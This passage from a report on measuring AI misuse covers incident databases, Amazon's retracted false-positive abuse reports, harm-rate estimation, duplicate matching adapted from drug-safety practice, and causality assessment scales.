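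Most of them had nothing to do with abuse either. Amazon had set its scanner to accept loose matches so that it wouldn't miss anything, and the spokesperson acknowledged that this produced many false positives. Staff later reviewed the year's results. In a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley on 22 April, Amazon (2026) gave the outcome:

| Amazon's reports from training data, 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
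| Sent to NCMEC | 1,098,047 |
| Confirmed as abuse material | 4,376 |
| False positives, which Amazon retracted | 1,093,671 (99.60%) |

These reports misled the public and were also useless to the police. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that the reports included neither the file nor its hash, and that it learned about the false positives only a week before Bloomberg published.

### What remained after the correction

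NCMEC published a breakdown in NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), a blog post dated 31 March. It put the total for 2025 at more than 1.5 million reports connected with generative AI, of which Amazon's training-data scans supplied 1.1 million. It divided the rest as follows:

| What the report described | Reports |
|---|---|
| Users altering or otherwise processing an abuse file with AI, with no text prompt | over 145,000 |
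| A connection with AI, but too little information to say what it was | over 133,000 |
| Users uploading an image and adding a text prompt to try to make abuse material | over 30,000 |
| Abuse material that other companies found in training data | over 12,000 |
| Users making or possessing AI-generated abuse material | over 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as sexual chats | about 3,000 |

These categories add up to about 330,000. Even with Amazon's reports included, the sum is about 70,000 below the published total. NCMEC doesn't explain the gap, and rounding could account for only part of it.

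The corrections to the public totals were incomplete. Amazon describes the false positives and the retraction in its own account of its 2025 work. But on 25 May, a month after the letter to Grassley, NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* still gave 1.5 million as the number of AI-related reports. It explained that 1.1 million of these had come from Amazon's training data and were of no use to investigators, but it didn't mention that nearly all of them were false matches or that Amazon had withdrawn them.

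The 2024 figure may need correcting too, because Amazon reported 30,744 items from training data that year. If it ticked the box for all of them, they made up almost half of the year's 67,000 reports, leaving about 36,000. Reports excluding Amazon's would then have risen roughly ninefold from 2024 to 2025, compared with 22-fold in the published totals.

Even ninefold growth is a large increase. The March breakdown includes about 182,000 reports of people making, possessing or trying to make AI-generated abuse material. In January, Pfefferkorn wrote that there had never been a massive increase in such material and that reports of it were very few. This was a reasonable reading of what NCMEC had told Bloomberg, but it went too far.

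Evidence from Britain also points to a real increase. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that finds abuse material and has it taken down, examine each file themselves. They confirmed 13 AI-generated videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025, according to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*. The number still depends on where the analysts looked, but false matches or an ambiguous checkbox can't explain it. AI-generated images were only 1% of the abuse images recorded in 2025 (4,586 of 449,298), according to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*.

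The CyberTipline form also missed cases. NCMEC staff labeled more than 158,000 files as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025, while companies had marked only about 11,000, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. One company's ticks greatly inflated the number of AI-related reports while others failed to mark most of the AI-generated files they sent, so no single correction factor could fix both errors.

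Pfefferkorn asked NCMEC to replace the single box with options that show what part AI played. NCMEC replied that it was already rebuilding the system, but that companies would still decide how much to tell it. Better options would have let Amazon describe its reports accurately, but a company that sends reports automatically might leave those options blank.

When a total jumps, an analyst can make a simpler check by seeing whether one sender caused it. This was possible in July 2025 because the Times had published Amazon's share. Without Amazon, the figure for the first half of 2025 was 105,000 instead of 485,000. The analyst can also check whether the rules have changed. CyberTipline reports from online platforms about child sex trafficking rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, after a new law required companies to send them. NCMEC attributes the rise to the law and considers the new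 figure more realistic, so the twelvefold increase mostly reflects earlier underreporting.

### A test against compulsory crash reports

For most kinds of harm, nobody has a complete count to compare with a news-based database. Self-driving cars in California are an exception. Companies that test them on public roads must report each collision to the state within ten days, as well as how far the cars drive. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares these reports with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. McGregor, who founded the database, co-wrote the paper.

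They first measured the correlation between the two monthly counts. A correlation of 1 would mean that the counts rose and fell in perfect step, and 0 that they had no straight-line relationship. The correlation was 0.123, so one count can account for about 1.5% (0.123 squared) of the variation in the other. Newspapers may report a crash some time after it happens, so the researchers also tried shifting one series by up to six months. The highest correlation was 0.199, with a shift of two months, and it wasn't statistically significant.

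They then used each source separately to sort every month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "rare and mitigated". The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months. Some matches would occur by luck, and given how often each source produced each phase, the researchers expected 9.7%. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds luck, as a share of the most it could:

Kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

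A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so the phase according to the database would have been almost no help in predicting the phase according to the state.

This was a hard test for the database. It had no self-driving incidents in 54% of months, which put those months in a phase that never occurred in the Californian data. It also covered other states and included Teslas with a human driver in charge, which the state's figures leave out. The database never had more than four incidents in a month, so chance would have obscured the pattern even if journalists had covered a constant share of crashes. The paper gives the length of the comparison as 85 months, although its dates span only 74, so the exact results may be slightly off. The test is good evidence against drawing conclusions from the database's monthly changes, but weaker evidence about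 whether the database would reveal a very large change over several years.

News coverage can make a database's records suggest the wrong trend. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, and the company suspended its service. Cruise's collisions in state records fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the AI Incident Database, however, self-driving incidents rose slightly over the next six months as the press covered the affair. The rise was small enough to be chance, but anyone relying on the database would have missed the fall.

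Abraham and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts could do better than a count of records by combining the incidents with their knowledge of the industry. Using only a database of incidents involving self-driving cars, the researchers identified Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its exit in 2023 as turning points. This is a weak test, because they already knew the history. Experts on misuse would also have a harder job, because fraudsters hide and are harder to identify than the owner of a crashed car.

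### How a blog post became a study

On 2 February 2026, the AI Incident Database published Atherton's summary of its 108 newest records. Under the heading "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model", Atherton described many scams in which a fake politician, newsreader or celebrity recommended an investment, and called deepfakes the front end of "an industrial fraud stack".

Four days later, according to Abraham and colleagues, the Guardian ran the headline "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". TechCentral.ie published *Deepfake fraud is increasingly widespread, according to study* (2026) on 9 February.

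Atherton's records support a claim about how these scams work, since the same method appears in Thailand, Sweden, Australia, Greece and elsewhere. Although the post wasn't presented as a study, its heading called this kind of fraud "increasingly widespread", which the records can't establish. The post gave no count of deepfake frauds for an earlier period and no estimate of how many people had seen the fake advertisements or how many cases the database had missed. Some of the new records were of older frauds, including one in Ottawa dated October 2023.

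Abraham and colleagues, who present the episode as a warning, also tried to measure the trend in deepfake incidents. They took 296 incidents from the database, dated March 2017 to September 2025, and adjusted the monthly counts for the growing use of deepfake software and for media attention. They estimated software use from the "stars" that users of the code-sharing site GitHub had given to eight deepfake programs, halving each star's weight every two years. They estimated media attention from the number of Google searches for "deepfake". A typical increase in searches was associated with 88% more recorded incidents, although the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

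The raw count rose sharply in 2023, but the count adjusted for use of the software rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. In a more detailed version of the analysis, however, the adjusted level was back near its long-run average from February to September 2025. The database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month in that period, more than in any earlier one, but the adjusted level fell because the software had become so much more popular. The researchers leave open whether deepfakes were causing less harm relative to use or their measure overstated the growth in use.

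Both adjustments are doubtful. GitHub stars show what interests programmers, but the students in Almendralejo used a commercial app. Searches for "deepfake" rise when newspapers run more stories, but also when there are more deepfakes, so adjusting for searches may remove part of the real increase. The statistical model also includes a long-term trend, and the adjusted series shows only departures from that trend. That series can help date a sudden change, but it can't show whether deepfake misuse has risen over the whole period.

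### Estimating harm and use separately

Mengesha and colleagues instead have an analyst begin with a precise question that names who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates the harm and the exposure separately for two periods, using the best sources for each, rather than trying to extract a trend from the incident records. The records supply only a minimum, since the true number of harms can't be lower than the number recorded.

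Dividing harm by exposure gives a rate, and the result goes into one of four categories:

| | Rate of harm rises | Rate of harm falls |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rises** | Escalating | Mitigating |
| **Exposure falls** | Concentrating | Receding |

If the evidence is too weak to say which way either one moved, the analyst leaves the question unclassified.

The number of reported incidents can rise while the rate falls, as happened with self-driving car crashes in the United States. Companies reported 537 crashes to the federal regulator for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. Over the same period, the estimated distance the cars drove rose from 57 million miles to 187 million, so reported crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to about 5.4.

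The researchers' main example is the question of how often chatbots respond harmfully to Americans who talk to them about suicide or self-harm. This is a malfunction, not misuse, but it shows each step of the method:

1. From published figures on ChatGPT's users and its share of web traffic, the researchers estimated that the number of Americans using chatbots each week rose from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
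2. OpenAI had said that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying that share to all chatbots gave about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
3. From OpenAI's tests of successive models, they estimated that 60% of responses in these conversations were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Applying those shares month by month gave 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

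| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.67 |
| Harmful share | 0.60 | 0.33 | × 0.56 |

There were 1.6 million more harmful conversations in 2025, but a given conversation was 44% less likely to be harmful. Mengesha and colleagues therefore classify the trend as mitigating. They stress that this label can apply even when the amount of harm is large and growing.

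To test how firm the result was, they treated each estimate as the middle of a range. The true number of harmful conversations could be anywhere from half to double the estimate, and the true number of relevant conversations could be within a factor of 1.5 of its estimate. For example, if 1.5 million of 5 million relevant conversations were harmful in 2024 and 5 million of 11 million were in 2025, the harmful share would have risen from 0.30 to 0.45. After many random draws from these ranges, the method gave a weight of 58.6% to mitigating, 9.8% to escalating and 31.6% to unclassifiable.

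Those weights don't capture the main weakness. The 0.60 for 2024 is the 60% that the researchers put in at the third step, not a separate finding. The fall to 0.33 comes entirely from OpenAI's tests of its own models, whose results the researchers applied to every other company's chatbot. If a rival's safeguards didn't improve, the real fall was smaller. An error in the number of users would matter less than the weights imply, because it would raise or lower both the harm and the exposure.

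### Why misuse resists the same method

Mengesha and colleagues also tried the method on three kinds of misuse. They could not classify AI-assisted cyberattacks or deepfake investment scams. They could classify voice-clone fraud only with a weak measure of exposure, which covered everyone at risk instead of just the people fraudsters targeted. They explain that the method assumes people encounter a risk through ordinary, recorded use. But attackers don't disclose what they are doing, and failed attacks mostly go unreported.

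For cyberattacks, the question was how many large financial companies suffered data breaches from AI-assisted attacks. The researchers used yearly breach figures published by the telecommunications company Verizon, comparing the years to October 2024 and October 2025. Breaches at financial companies known to have at least 1,000 employees fell from 117 to 50, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The company's size was unknown in most cases, and the group of organizations that send data to Verizon changes every year, so the fall at large companies may reflect gaps and changes in the data rather than fewer breaches. Because no source showed which breaches involved AI, the researchers assumed that almost all sophisticated attacks now do. Under that assumption, the figures can't show whether AI's role in these attacks is growing. The number of failed attacks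 was also unknown, so the researchers couldn't calculate what share of attacks succeeded.

FBI records do not show how many Americans lost money to investment scams that used deepfakes. The FBI received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025, and reported losses rose from $6.57 billion to $8.65 billion. It first published a separate section on AI for 2025, when about 4,400 of the investment fraud complaints, or 6%, mentioned AI. But 85% of that year's investment fraud complaints concerned a type of cryptocurrency scam that the FBI associates with synthetic media. The share involving deepfakes could be between 6% and 85%, or outside that range, and there is no comparable figure for 2024. Older surveys suggest that only about one fraud victim in 20 complains to an official body or consumer organization.

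The answer also depends on what counts as exposure. About 249 million American adults use the internet, a number that has barely changed, and investment fraud complaints per user rose by 52%. A better measure would be the number of times scammers approached somebody. If approaches had doubled between 2024 and 2025 (an invented figure), complaints per approach would have fallen by 24%, which would show that people had become better at spotting scams. Security companies report steep rises in attempted deepfake fraud, so Mengesha and colleagues suspect that something like this happened, though they regard it as only a guess.

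Incident records did little to narrow the answer. The AI Incident Database had 13 matching records for 2024 and 21 for 2025, and the estimated number of victims in the 2025 records ranged from 23 to 970,166. For harms that are common enough, the researchers recommend population surveys and platform data instead. Surveyors could ask a random sample of people every year how many suspicious investment offers they had received and whether they had lost money. The answers would supply both the numerator and the denominator of the rate, and they wouldn't depend on which victims had complained or which scams had made the news.

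## How are several reports of one incident recognised?

Editors and software recognize several reports of one incident by comparing details such as the date, the place and the money lost. A shared case number can show at once that two reports describe the same incident, but many reports don't have one, and accounts of the same event often conflict. The details that best identify an incident also tend to identify its victim, so collectors should match reports before they remove any details for publication.

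A *duplicate* is a second record of an incident already in the database. Drug regulators have studied duplicates for decades because each report they receive normally starts out as its own record.

### How one patient becomes several records

If a patient has a severe reaction to a medicine, she and her doctor may both report it to the regulator. The doctor may also tell the manufacturer, which must by law send in its own report. Months later, somebody may file the news of her recovery as a new case instead of adding it to the old one. *An Evaluation of Duplicate Adverse Event Reports Characteristics* (Janiczak, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025) describes all these routes into the FDA's database. Companies must also report cases they find in medical journals, so several makers of the same drug may submit the same article.

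Kiguba, Isabirye and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating duplication in pharmacovigilance databases*, reviewed 58 publications on the problem and found very different rates:

| Reports | Share that were duplicates |
|---|---|
| VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database, 2000–2010 | 2.5% |
| VigiBase reports taken from published literature | 11% |
| The FDA's database, by 2000 | 5–20% |
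| The FDA's reports from published literature, early 2021 | 66–87% |
| The FDA's reports of low platelet counts with quinine, 1974–2000 | 20% (28 of 141) |

The 2.5% figure covers only the half of VigiBase's reports that had enough information to check. The rate also varied widely between countries, from 0.7% in Spain to 15% in Austria and the Czech Republic.

Janiczak and colleagues examined 2,297 reports from 12 FDA safety reviews and found that 901 belonged to 237 sets of duplicates, the largest with 21 reports. The 2,297 reports therefore described 1,633 cases. Reviews like these probably contain a higher share of duplicates than the FDA's database as a whole. The share ranged from zero in one review to 94% in another, so no single correction would work for every drug.

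Duplicates can create a false signal or hide a real one, because they distort the reporting odds ratio just as publicity does. A product's ratio for an event doubles if every report of that event with the product is duplicated, and halves if the reports of that event with other products are duplicated instead. Janiczak and colleagues consider hidden signals more insidious than false ones, since nobody investigates a signal that doesn't appear.

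Duplicates also give extra weight to dramatic cases. In the FDA sample, 97% of the duplicates described a serious outcome, compared with 83% of the other reports. A misuse database that failed to combine reports of the same incident would probably have the same bias, because a shocking fraud attracts more articles than an ordinary one.

### Matching case numbers

The simplest method is to look for identical case numbers. The FDA gives each case a number, which stays the same when someone sends in more information, so an analyst can keep the latest version and discard the rest. *Pancreatic and biliary safety signals of GLP-1 receptor agonists and tirzepatide*, a 2026 study of diabetes and weight-loss drugs, used this method to remove 3.4 million of 21.6 million raw records, about 16%.

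Matching reports by case number is quick, but it can't connect two companies' reports about the same patient if the reports have different numbers. Researchers can look for reports that match on everything else. *Completeness of spontaneously reported adverse drug reactions in 4 databases* also treated FDA reports with different case numbers as duplicates if nine other fields were identical.

Such a strict rule probably misses most duplicates of this kind. Janiczak and colleagues compared seven fields within each of their 237 sets, and all seven agreed in only 39 sets, or 16%. The country matched in 97% of sets and the patient's sex in 94%, but the coded list of reactions matched in only 29%, since two people can describe the same illness in different terms. *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* used a looser rule that also accepts pairs with one missing item or a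 one-character difference, which catches typing errors but not differences in wording.

Kiguba and colleagues recommend that each case get a worldwide number that nobody changes when forwarding the report. This would help when one organization passes a report to another, but not when two people report the same incident separately. In the invented bail fraud, neither the bank nor the voice-cloning company knew that the other had a file, so neither could have used the other's number.

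### Scoring how well two reports agree

When two reports share no common number, software can add up the evidence that they describe the same case. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which runs VigiBase, has done this for more than a decade with a program called vigiMatch. *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2026) describes the original method and a new version.

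The original method gives each field a score. If two reports agree on a field, the score in bits is:

log2(m/u)

Here *m* is the chance that two reports of the same incident agree on the field, and *u* is the chance that two unrelated reports do. If the reports disagree, the score is log2((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative. A field that is blank in either report adds nothing. A match on a rare detail scores higher because unrelated reports seldom share it. For instance, two reports that name the same unusual drug are better evidence of a duplicate than two that name paracetamol.

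Suppose an editor wants to know whether a bank's complaint file and a newspaper article describe the same bail fraud. All the chances in this table are invented:

| Field | m | u | m/u | Bits if they agree | Bits if they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 0.9 | 0.01 | 90 | 6.49 | −3.31 |
| Country | 0.95 | 0.2 | 4.75 | 2.25 | −4.00 |
| Sum lost | 0.8 | 0.001 | 800 | 9.64 | −2.32 |
| Technique | 0.7 | 0.1 | 7 | 2.81 | −1.58 |
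| **All four agree** | | | **2,394,000** | **21.19** | |

Adding the bits is the same as multiplying the ratios, so agreement on all four fields is about 2.4 million times as likely for a duplicate as for an unrelated pair. That is not yet the chance that this pair is a duplicate, because almost all pairs in a database are unrelated. If the odds before looking at the fields are 1 in 100,000, then:

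2,394,000 × 1/100,000 = about 24 to 1

The pair is therefore a duplicate with a probability of about 96%. A database of 100,000 unrelated records and one true match gives the same answer. An unrelated record agrees on all four fields once in 5 million times, so the editor should expect 0.02 false matches. The true match agrees on all four 48% of the time, so the odds that a matching record is a duplicate are 0.48 to 0.02, or 24 to 1.

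The other 52% of true duplicates disagree on at least one field. If the bank recorded the technique as a telephone scam and the newspaper called it a voice clone, the odds that both reports describe the same incident fall from 24:1 to about 1:1, and someone has to read both.

The calculation assumes the fields are independent. If fraudsters who use cloned voices usually ask for about the same amount, the total overstates the evidence from a match on both technique and amount. VigiMatch adjusts for some links of this kind, such as those between drugs that doctors often prescribe together.

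A larger database needs more evidence for each match. In their test on 27 million drug reports, Barrett and colleagues used the new version and found roughly one true duplicate per 380 million random pairs. At that rate, a pair with the 21 bits of evidence in the example would have only about a 1 in 160 chance of being a duplicate.

The new version learns how much weight to give each kind of evidence from pairs that people have labeled. It also uses dates from the free text and accounts for which drugs and reactions are common in each country. Of 100 pairs of drug reports that it flagged, 54 were true duplicates, compared with 41 for the old version. Across different test sets, it found 40% to 86% of the known duplicates, compared with 24% to 53% for the old version.

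Almost half of the flagged pairs of drug reports were not duplicates, so deleting flagged reports automatically would remove many genuine cases. Kiguba and colleagues say a person should always confirm a suspected duplicate. But in an earlier evaluation that Barrett and colleagues cite, assessors at national regulators had so many false alarms to check that they rejected some true duplicates.

The country adjustment matters for AI misuse as well. In one African country with 19,042 reports, the old version flagged 42,933 pairs, and deleting the suspected duplicates would have removed nearly a third of the country's reports. A doctor checked 15 of the pairs and found no true duplicates. The new version flagged 409 pairs, and six of the 15 checked were true duplicates. These samples are small, but the cause is clear. Drugs that are common in one country may be rare worldwide, so the old version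 treated a match on them as stronger evidence of duplication than it was. An AI database could make the same mistake with its cluster of records from Kosovo. Two reports of a fake election video there may seem too similar to be separate, but only if they are compared with records from the rest of the world.

### Why matching should come before redaction

The date and the sum lost are the most useful fields for matching the two bail fraud reports, but they could also help a neighbor recognize the mother. If the collector removes both before anyone compares the reports, the country and the technique still agree, but they contribute only 5 bits of evidence, and the odds that the reports describe the same incident fall to about 1 in 3,000. Among 100,000 unrelated records, about 2,000 would agree on country and technique by chance.

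Other ways of hiding details have very different effects:

| What the editor can compare | Odds that the pair is a duplicate |
|---|---|
| Date, country, sum and technique | 24 to 1 |
| Date, country and sum | 3.4 to 1 |
| Month, country, range of loss and technique | 1 in 100 |
| Country and technique | 1 in 3,000 |

In the third row, duplicates are assumed to agree on the month and the range of loss 95% of the time, and unrelated reports to agree on the month 10% of the time and on the range of loss 30% of the time. Even this modest blurring makes the match useless. Hiding the technique, the field most likely to help an attacker, does much less damage to matching.

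Drug databases have the same difficulty. National regulators often hold much more information than they share with VigiBase, which no longer contains the patients' initials that the old version of vigiMatch used. Some regulators gave Barrett and colleagues lists of confirmed duplicates, but the VigiBase versions of some pairs had too little detail for even a human reader to recognize them as duplicates. Even without initials, the new version of vigiMatch outperformed the old one, so a better method can make up for some of the lost detail, but not all.

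The FDA's public data leaves out the written account of what happened to the patient, so outside researchers can't use it as evidence that two reports are duplicates. Janiczak and colleagues had access to these accounts and used a language model to score their similarity. The median score was 0.87 for duplicates and 0.48 for unrelated reports. The scores separated duplicates from unrelated reports less clearly when all the reports came from the same safety review and so concerned similar drugs and reactions. In that setting, a threshold that caught 92% of duplicates also flagged 30% of unrelated pairs.

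Collectors should therefore match the full reports first, remove the sensitive details afterwards, and publish the result of the match. Canada's drug regulator does something like this by marking known duplicates in a separate field of its public database. Outsiders can then count each case once without seeing the details that connected the reports. A misuse database could give all the reports of one fraud the same incident number, even if the public version left out the date and the sum.

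Someone would need the full reports to match them, and in the bail fraud nobody has them all. The bank and the voice-cloning company can each check only their own files for duplicates. They would need to send their reports to an organization they both trusted, such as a regulator or an independent body with a legal duty of confidentiality. That organization would have to keep the details after publication, because a report that arrives a year later may describe the same incident.

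A collection of victims' names and losses would attract thieves, so the organization should hold no more than it needs. It could leave out working prompts and methods for bypassing a consent check, since a general label for the technique is enough for matching and adds only 2.81 of the 21.19 bits. Banks and companies could also convert account numbers into codes and give the organization only the codes to compare. This protects the original numbers, but it works only when those numbers match exactly.

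### How AI databases combine reports

The AI Incident Database relies on human editors to recognise duplicate reports. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to search the existing records for the names of people and systems, alternative spellings, places and distinctive phrases before opening a new one. A later lawsuit or a regulator's response belongs with the original incident. An editor who can't tell whether an event is new should keep the report and ask for a review. When editors retire a duplicate record's number, that number redirects readers to the surviving record.

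Drug regulators often combine duplicates into a "master report" and keep the originals so that others can check the decision. The choice of what to include matters because one duplicate can contain critical information that the others lack, as Janiczak and colleagues have seen. The AI Incident Database avoids some of this problem by attaching every article to the incident. Readers can see where the accounts differ, although the short description can give only one version.

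Kumar and colleagues collected 602 candidate records for the Agent Incident Registry from 17 kinds of source. They used software to suggest which records described the same incident, based on shared identifiers, sources or quotations, similar titles, or the same company and date. A curator reviewed every suggested match and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records. The registry preserves each decision, so outsiders can check how the researchers reached that total.

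At the OECD's monitor, software does all the matching. It finds the ten existing entries whose summaries are most similar to that of a new event, then uses a language model to determine whether any of them belong with it. But the OECD collects articles for only four days after an event and acknowledges that later articles are likely to become separate events. News about a fraud can continue for years, through an arrest, a trial and an appeal, and each stage could produce a new entry.

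Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and composite stories, which describe a general pattern, when they reduced the monitor's 77 entries on chatbots and self-harm for 2025 to three individual cases. They don't say how many of the 74 discarded entries were duplicates, so their check doesn't provide a duplicate rate.

Human editing didn't solve the whole problem. The same search of the AI Incident Database found 12 records for 2025, of which six described individual people, three described safety tests and three were composite stories. Matching can remove a second account of an incident, but composite stories need a different rule because they describe a general pattern and may not duplicate any particular record.

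### One campaign, thousands of victims

Suppose the bail fraudster called 40 families in ten days, 12 of them paid, and newspapers covered three of the cases. The voice-cloning company might count one campaign, because it closed one account. The police might count 12 victims, and a database built from news reports might list three incidents. These counts differ because each uses a different unit, not because any of them contains a duplicate.

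Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, illustrate this problem with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against many families. An editor could record the scandal as one incident or as a separate incident for each family. Influence campaigns are even harder to divide into incidents, because they can continue for years on several platforms, and journalists often describe the whole operation without enough detail to separate its parts.

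The AI Incident Database has tried to reduce the work of recording similar events by introducing the "variant". *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) defines a variant as an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as a known incident. Its example is a facial recognition system that repeatedly misidentifies Palestinians at Israeli checkpoints. Writing a full record for each mistake would soon overwhelm editors, so they could record later cases as variants of the first. The paper also proposes an identifier that combines the database, incident and variant, so that other databases could refer to a variant without confusion. AIID:500.3, for example, would be the third variant of incident 500 in the AI Incident Database.

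The variant category suits malfunctions better than misuse. Editors often don't know which system a fraudster used, so they can't tell whether two frauds involved the same one. The definition also groups incidents by how they happened rather than by who was responsible. Two unrelated fraudsters who use the same cloning service in the same way could therefore produce variants of one incident, and frauds by a single gang might not count as variants if the gang switches between services.

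The Agent Incident Registry gives each campaign one record, however many victims it had. This stops one prolific attacker from dominating a comparison of methods. But a campaign with thousands of victims also counts the same as an attack on one company, and Kumar and colleagues warn readers not to assume that equal numbers of records mean equal numbers of people affected.

Atherton and McGregor now allow a campaign and an event within it to have separate entries, provided that each entry is useful and has enough evidence. For example, the database has an entry for a deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, as well as broader entries on Russian disinformation. Separate entries make individual events easier to find, but an analyst who adds up all the entries may count some events twice. A field linking each event to its campaign would prevent this.

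Even if no records overlapped, a total would mix records of very different sizes. On the AI Incident Database's *unknown generative ai tools* page, one incident covers 16 deepfake pornography websites that together had more than 200 million visits in six months. Another covers a single fake investment scheme that used the likeness of Guernsey's chief minister.

The best solution is probably to keep one record per campaign, with separate fields for the number of attempts and the number of known victims. Mengesha and colleagues do part of this by giving each record a lowest and highest plausible number of harms. The range can be so wide that it is almost useless, as it was for deepfake investment scams, but it still shows readers how uncertain the number is, which a simple count would not.

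Campaigns also make duplicates harder to recognize. If the fraudster used the same script and asked all 40 families for $9,000, then the country, sum and technique can't distinguish one victim from another, and only the date helps. If two different victims share a date one time in ten, agreement on it adds log2(0.9/0.1), or about 3 bits, instead of the 21 in the original example. Mass vaccination causes the same difficulty, because many similar people receive the same product within a few days. The old version of vigiMatch raised so many false alarms on vaccine reports that the Uppsala centre stopped using it for them.

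Barrett and colleagues checked the pairs of reports that their programs had flagged and labelled each pair as duplicate, otherwise related, or neither. Editors of misuse records could do the same, using "otherwise related" for reports about two victims of one campaign. To tell those victims apart, they would need a more personal detail, such as the telephone number that the fraudster called, which is another reason to match reports before redacting them.

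## How is it decided whether AI contributed to the harm?

Drug-safety staff judge whether a medicine contributed to a harm by asking when the harm began, what happened after the patient stopped or restarted the medicine, and what else could explain the harm. This is called a *causality assessment*, a structured judgement of how likely it is that the medicine played a part. Editors of misuse records can use the same approach, but they often have to find out first whether the offender used AI at all, and if so, which system.

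### Why a drug report shows only suspicion

A single report may describe a coincidence, and even a large number of reports doesn't prove what caused the harm. In the World Health Organization's database, Fusaroli and colleagues found 167 reports of ischemic stroke (a blocked blood vessel in the brain) with insulin, compared with 114 expected from reports about other drugs. But people take insulin because they have diabetes, which itself raises the risk of stroke. Among reports about patients with diabetes, the researchers found 81 reports of stroke with insulin, compared with 166 expected.

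People who analyze misuse records can easily make the same mistake. If frauds committed with one chatbot bring in unusually large sums, the chatbot may be especially helpful to fraudsters, or experienced gangs may prefer it.

According to the Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Clinical assessment*, the centre's staff typically need more than one report to identify a safety signal. They judge a series of reports using the Bradford Hill criteria, a 1965 list of considerations such as how strong and consistent a link is. For single reports, the centre and the World Health Organization (WHO) developed a simpler system of categories.

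### Two ways to judge a single case

The WHO-UMC system has six categories, and its guidance is deliberately loose, so assessors rely on their own judgement. New Zealand's regulator uses almost the same six, with the criteria set out in Medsafe's *Adverse Reaction Reporting*:

| Category | What the assessor finds |
|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing, no other explanation, recovery after stopping, recurrence after restarting (if restarting was appropriate), and a recognizable effect |
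| Probable | Timing fits, another cause is unlikely, and the patient improved after stopping |
| Possible | Timing fits, but another illness or medicine could explain the event, or important details are missing |
| Unlikely | The timing makes a link improbable, and something else may explain the event |
| Unclassified | The assessor needs more data |
| Unclassifiable | The data are insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can get more |

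The other common method is the Naranjo scale, a questionnaire that researchers at the University of Toronto published in 1981. LiverTox, a US government reference work on liver injury, lists the ten questions and the points for each answer. An answer of "Don't know" always scores 0.

The last column shows the scores for an invented case. A woman starts an antibiotic on Monday and develops a rash on Wednesday. Her doctor sees the rash, stops the drug, and finds no other cause after a thorough search. The rash clears within a week, and the doctor doesn't restart the drug. The package leaflet lists rash as a side effect.

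| Question | Yes | No | Rash case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do earlier conclusive reports describe this reaction? | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Did the event begin after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 | +2 |
| Did it improve after the patient stopped the drug or took a specific antidote? | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Did it return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 | 0 |
| Could something else have caused it alone? | −1 | +2 | +2 |
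| Did it return with a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Did tests find a toxic level of the drug? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Did it get worse with a higher dose or better with a lower one? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Had the patient reacted this way to the same or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| **Total** | | | **7** |

A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". The rash is therefore a "probable" reaction, and it is also "probable" under the WHO-UMC criteria.

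If the doctor had restarted the drug and the rash had returned, the total would be 9, or definite. If the woman had also had a virus that could cause the same rash, it would be 4, or possible. If the report had said only that a doctor saw a rash in a patient on this antibiotic, with no dates or follow-up, the total would be 2, even though the same thing had happened to the patient. A low score can therefore result from missing information as well as from a weak link between the drug and the rash.

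High scores do seem informative. Murayama, Sakuma and colleagues (2018), in *Improving the assessment of adverse drug reactions using the Naranjo Algorithm*, studied 1,579 suspected reactions among hospital patients in Japan. Doctors who reviewed the cases accepted 997 as real reactions, including 94% of those that scored at least 5. However, this shows only that high scores tend to agree with doctors' judgments, which can also be wrong.

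### How well assessors agree

*Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (Mouton, Mehta and colleagues, 2017) compared how four experienced assessors judged whether a drug had caused harm in 48 cases from South African hospitals. For each case, two assessors used the WHO-UMC categories and the other two used the Liverpool tool, a flowchart based on the Naranjo questions. The WHO-UMC pairs chose the same category in 34 cases, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.61. The Liverpool pairs agreed in 22 cases, with a kappa of 0.27.

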